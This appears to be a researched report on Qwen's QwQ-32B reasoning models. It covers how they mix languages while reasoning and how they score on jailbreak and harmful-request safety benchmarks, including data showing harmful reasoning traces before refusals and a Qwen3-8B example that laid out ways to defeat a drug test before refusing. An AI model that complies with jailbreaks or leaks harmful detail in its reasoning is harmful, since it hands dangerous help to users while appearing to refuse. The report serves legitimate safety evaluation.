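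The loss on MATH-500 may overstate the value of mixing, since blocking a model's preferred word can disrupt its reasoning whatever the language. The effect appears smaller in a finer test, in which Li and colleagues compared what happened with and without a language switch at individual points in the text, including some where they had forced one. Of the 2,144 points in their MATH-500 test set, they classed the switch as neutral at 1,699, helpful at 241 and harmful at 204. When they used a small additional model to decide when the preview should switch, accuracy rose by 1.62 percentage points on MATH-500 and 2.92 on the Gaokao questions.

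### Prompts in other languages

The final release is likely to mix languages more when the prompt is in neither English nor Chinese. Wang and colleagues tested reasoning models, including QwQ-32B, in 15 languages and found that mixing was most common with such prompts. The models often reasoned partly in English or Chinese and then gave the final answer in the user's language. Users might not notice the mixing unless they read the reasoning, which they may then be unable to follow.

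Wang and colleagues found that reasoning stayed mostly in Chinese when the prompts were in Chinese, which seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' 29.2%. Much of the difference comes from the methods. Wang and colleagues identified the main language of each line, so they would usually miss a single English word in a Chinese line.

Harder problems produced more language mixing. Wang and colleagues scored each model by entropy, which is zero when every line is in one language and rises as lines spread more evenly across several. Averaged across languages, QwQ-32B scored 0.09 on elementary mathematics, 0.34 on high school mathematics and 0.35 on college mathematics. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 0.84 on the college questions, so QwQ-32B was not unusually prone to mixing. Wang and colleagues did not test the preview, so it is unclear whether the improvement in Chinese extends to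 these languages.

Forcing a model to reason in the user's language could make it less accurate. When Wang and colleagues restricted three distilled DeepSeek models to the Latin alphabet, the models' accuracy on Hindi logic puzzles rose by 44% to 115%. When restricted to Hindi's script, the models failed almost completely. Wang and colleagues did not try this with QwQ-32B, which finished nearly all of the Hindi puzzles but solved only 9% to 22% of them, depending on difficulty, compared with 85% to 99% in English.

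## What is known about the safety of the two models

Qwen's November safety warning named no specific harm. It could mean that the model helps with crimes, that it refuses but reveals dangerous details in its reasoning trace, or that its answers are biased or politically restricted. Outsiders have tested how both models respond to harmful requests, but they have much less evidence about the traces and almost none about bias or political restrictions.

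### Harmful requests

In *SAFECHAIN*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested the preview and eleven other reasoning models on the 310 openly harmful requests in StrongReject and on 250 prompts picked at random from WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards). They used Llama-Guard, Meta's classifier for unsafe text, to judge the trace and the answer together.

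With greedy decoding, 97.1% of the preview's responses to StrongReject were safe and nine were unsafe, the best result of the twelve models. On WildJailbreak, 64.0% of its responses were safe, the second-best result, with a margin of error of about six points either way. Sky-T1, a reasoning model that another group built from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, gave safe responses to StrongReject only 51.4% of the time. According to Jiang and colleagues, the preview was also built from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

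Jiang and colleagues also collected five responses to each of 50 jailbreaks at a temperature of 0.7. Two-thirds of the preview's responses were safe, but all five were safe for only 46% of the jailbreaks, so five attempts were enough to get an unsafe response from the other 54%. If every jailbreak had been equally likely to succeed, only about 13% would have produced five safe responses, so the preview must resist some jailbreaks much better than others.

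Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models*, tested the final release on StrongReject and WildJailbreak, using OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge whether the model refused. The model refused 95.0% of the StrongReject requests but only 10.65% of the WildJailbreak requests. The ordinary Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct refused 95.0% and 13.3%, respectively. Two other reasoning models built on it, s1.1-32B and OpenThinker-32B, refused fewer than half of the StrongReject requests. Training for reasoning can evidently make a model much less likely to refuse such requests, and Qwen seems to have mostly avoided this.

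### Whether safety improved between the releases

The 64.0% and 10.65% figures come from different studies and can't be compared, as the scores of two other models tested in both studies show. The gap therefore doesn't establish that the final release is far worse at resisting jailbreaks.

| Model | StrongReject, safe (Jiang) | StrongReject, refused (Zhao) | WildJailbreak, safe (Jiang) | WildJailbreak, refused (Zhao) |
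|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preview | 97.1% | not tested | 64.0% | not tested |
| Final release | not tested | 95.0% | not tested | 10.65% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.7% | 95.6% | 62.8% | 10.75% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 55.3% | 89.2% | 67.2% | 28.25% |

DeepSeek-R1 scores 52 points lower on WildJailbreak in Zhao and colleagues' study than in Jiang and colleagues', almost exactly the gap between the two QwQ models. DeepSeek-R1's scores probably differ partly because Jiang and colleagues counted safe responses, while Zhao and colleagues counted refusals. A harmless reply that doesn't refuse would count only toward Jiang and colleagues' score. The studies also used different judges and may have used different prompts.

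DeepSeek-R1's relative scores vary too much between the two studies for it to serve as a baseline for detecting a modest change between the QwQ releases. On StrongReject, R1-Distill-Llama-70B scored 29 points below DeepSeek-R1 in one study and six points below it in the other. On WildJailbreak, the QwQ preview scored 1.2 points above DeepSeek-R1 and the final release 0.1 points below, which would suggest that little changed if the baseline were reliable.

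*FlagEval Findings Report* (BAAI FlagEval Team, 2025), a broader comparison, has no safety results for either QwQ model. None of these evaluations tested both models on the same prompts with the same judge, so they cannot show whether safety improved between November and March.

### Harmful reasoning behind a safe answer

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* that an open-weight model's reasoning trace is part of its visible output. If the trace contains working instructions for something harmful, the user can still read them even when the model refuses at the end. A test that checks only final answers would count that response as safe.

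Zhao and colleagues judged the final release's traces and answers separately on WildJailbreak.

| | Safe answer | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe trace | 3.10% | 5.45% |
| Unsafe trace | 7.55% | 83.90% |

Latif and colleagues count a response as unsafe if either the reasoning trace or the answer is unsafe. About 71% of the final release's safe answers to these prompts came after an unsafe trace, so its unsafe rate rises from 89.35% for answers alone to 96.9% by this measure.

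These figures cover only jailbreaks, not how often the final release writes something harmful before refusing a plain request. That could matter more, because the model refuses nearly all plain requests. Among DeepSeek's R1 models, Jiang and colleagues found unsafe traces behind safe answers in 22.4% of responses to StrongReject but only 8.1% on WildJailbreak. They did not do this analysis for the preview, and chose the R1 models because those clearly mark where the trace ends.

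Zhao and colleagues also forced the models to skip their reasoning by inserting an empty trace, which made every reasoning model they tested safer, including QwQ-32B. This remedy is awkward, though, because people use the model mainly for its reasoning.

*HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,018 harmful or partly harmful traces, 140 of them from QwQ-32B. A language model labelled the role of every sentence, using examples that people had labelled. In the QwQ-32B traces, 75.1% of sentences advanced the harmful request, for example by supplying technical details or inventing an innocent motive for the user. Only 6.4% worked against it, for example by noting a risk or suggesting a safer alternative. Of the four models in the collection, QwQ-32B had the highest share of harmful sentences and the lowest share of protective ones.

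Kakkar and colleagues say that many of the models complied without explicit jailbreaking techniques "such as weight editing or fine-tuning". But some of the prompts were themselves attacks, so plain requests may not always have been enough. The collection can't be used to estimate how often QwQ-32B complies, because it includes only traces that were at least partly harmful.

The traces came from *ReasoningShield* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which doesn't give a rate either. Apart from an extra set of harmless questions, the researchers sampled their training data to contain roughly four harmful and two potentially harmful traces for every four safe ones, so the proportions reflect their design and not the models' behaviour. It is also unclear which QwQ model they used, because they call it QwQ-32B but cite the preview's release post.

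Li, Wang and colleagues show why harmful traces are hard to detect. They tested several safety classifiers on answers and traces from commercial models, using the F1 score, which has a maximum of 100 and falls when a classifier misses harmful text or flags safe text. Llama-Guard 4 scored 45.3 on answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 23.0 on its traces. Traces are much longer than answers, and a safe conclusion can cause a classifier to miss harmful text that came before it.

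The preview's 97.1% is approximate, since it depends on how Llama-Guard classified long responses. Jiang and colleagues checked the classifier against human labels on 272 responses from six reasoning models, including the preview, and it matched the labels 88.2% of the time. That is accurate enough to separate the preview from a model scoring 51%, but an error rate of nearly 12% is too high to establish that only 2.9% of the preview's responses were unsafe.

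### Political questions and bias

Soon after the preview's release, Indie Hackers, a website for technology entrepreneurs, reported that Qwen had trained it not to answer questions that could be considered political, although the news site TechCrunch found that it did answer some. A few questions from journalists can show that a restriction exists and is inconsistent, but not how much it covers.

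Indie Hackers linked the restriction to Chinese government guidelines that require language models to be seen to endorse "socialist values". A company can meet such rules by filtering the output of its own service or by training the model to avoid certain answers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the trained behaviour but not the company's filter. A user in another country could therefore get a model that avoids Chinese politics even though no local law requires it.

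The rules also make Qwen's safety item harder to interpret, because a Chinese developer's "enhanced safety measures" could include making the model avoid forbidden political answers more reliably. A user who wanted a straight answer about Chinese history would consider that a new fault. Qwen did not say whether it meant this.

Bias is even less well documented. None of the evaluations above gives a separate rate of biased or politically restricted answers for either model.

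### Safety in later Qwen models

Qwen3 allows a cleaner test of whether reasoning itself makes a model less safe, because users can turn its thinking on or off without changing the model. Latif and colleagues sent harmful requests to four sizes of Qwen3 in both modes and used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge the final answers.

| Qwen3 model | Unsafe answers, thinking off | Unsafe answers, thinking on |
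|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% |

Thinking made the answers less safe at every size, although the difference for the 8-billion-parameter model was small enough to be due to chance. The tested models are much smaller than QwQ-32B, and the effect was smaller in the two larger ones, so it may not occur at 32 billion parameters.

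The contrast between plain requests and jailbreaks also persisted in Qwen3-14B, a later Qwen model. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) found that it gave unsafe responses to 4% of 50 plain harmful questions. When they disguised the same questions using two automated attack methods, the rate rose to 84% with one and 92% with the other.

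Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-14B on 1,000 examples of safe reasoning and 100 harmless questions. In their most carefully designed version, the unsafe rates under attack fell to 2% and 18%. The model also refused more harmless questions, 10.7% instead of 2.7%, and its average score in math and programming fell from 80.0 to 76.6. They did not try this on QwQ-32B, but its users could, because its weights are open.

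The FlagEval team's results suggest that Qwen's models became safer during 2025. The team's harm score is higher when a model gives more useful help with a harmful request. With thinking on, Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 30.0% on plain harmful requests and 63.5% on jailbreaks. A revised version, labelled 2507, scored 9.2% and 17.7%. But when the team used another model to check the answers to the plain requests for harmful detail, it found more in the revised version (29.7%, compared with 16.8% for the original). The improvement is clearer in the newer Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, which scored lower than both versions on all three measures, at 5.8%, 4.2% and 7.8%.

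Harmful traces remain a problem in at least some later models. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which someone asks Qwen3-8B how to get round a drug test. The model refuses, but only after setting out detailed methods in its trace. This example doesn't show how often either QwQ model does the same.

Qwen's own documents now contain more information about safety, though not about QwQ. In 2025 Qwen released Qwen3Guard, a classifier that checks prompts and responses for unsafe content. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), it had the best results on 8 of 14 public English benchmarks. Developers can choose whether it treats controversial material as safe or unsafe. The benchmarks test how well Qwen3Guard recognises harmful content, so the results don't show how often Qwen's other models produce it.

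A developer running QwQ-32B could use Qwen3Guard to supply some of the protection that Qwen said the preview lacked, but it would work less well on reasoning traces. When Wu and colleagues tested the largest version, which has 8 billion parameters, its F1 score was 88.4 on prompts, 83.6 on final answers and only 75.7 on traces. For a public product, it would be safer to also hide the traces from users.
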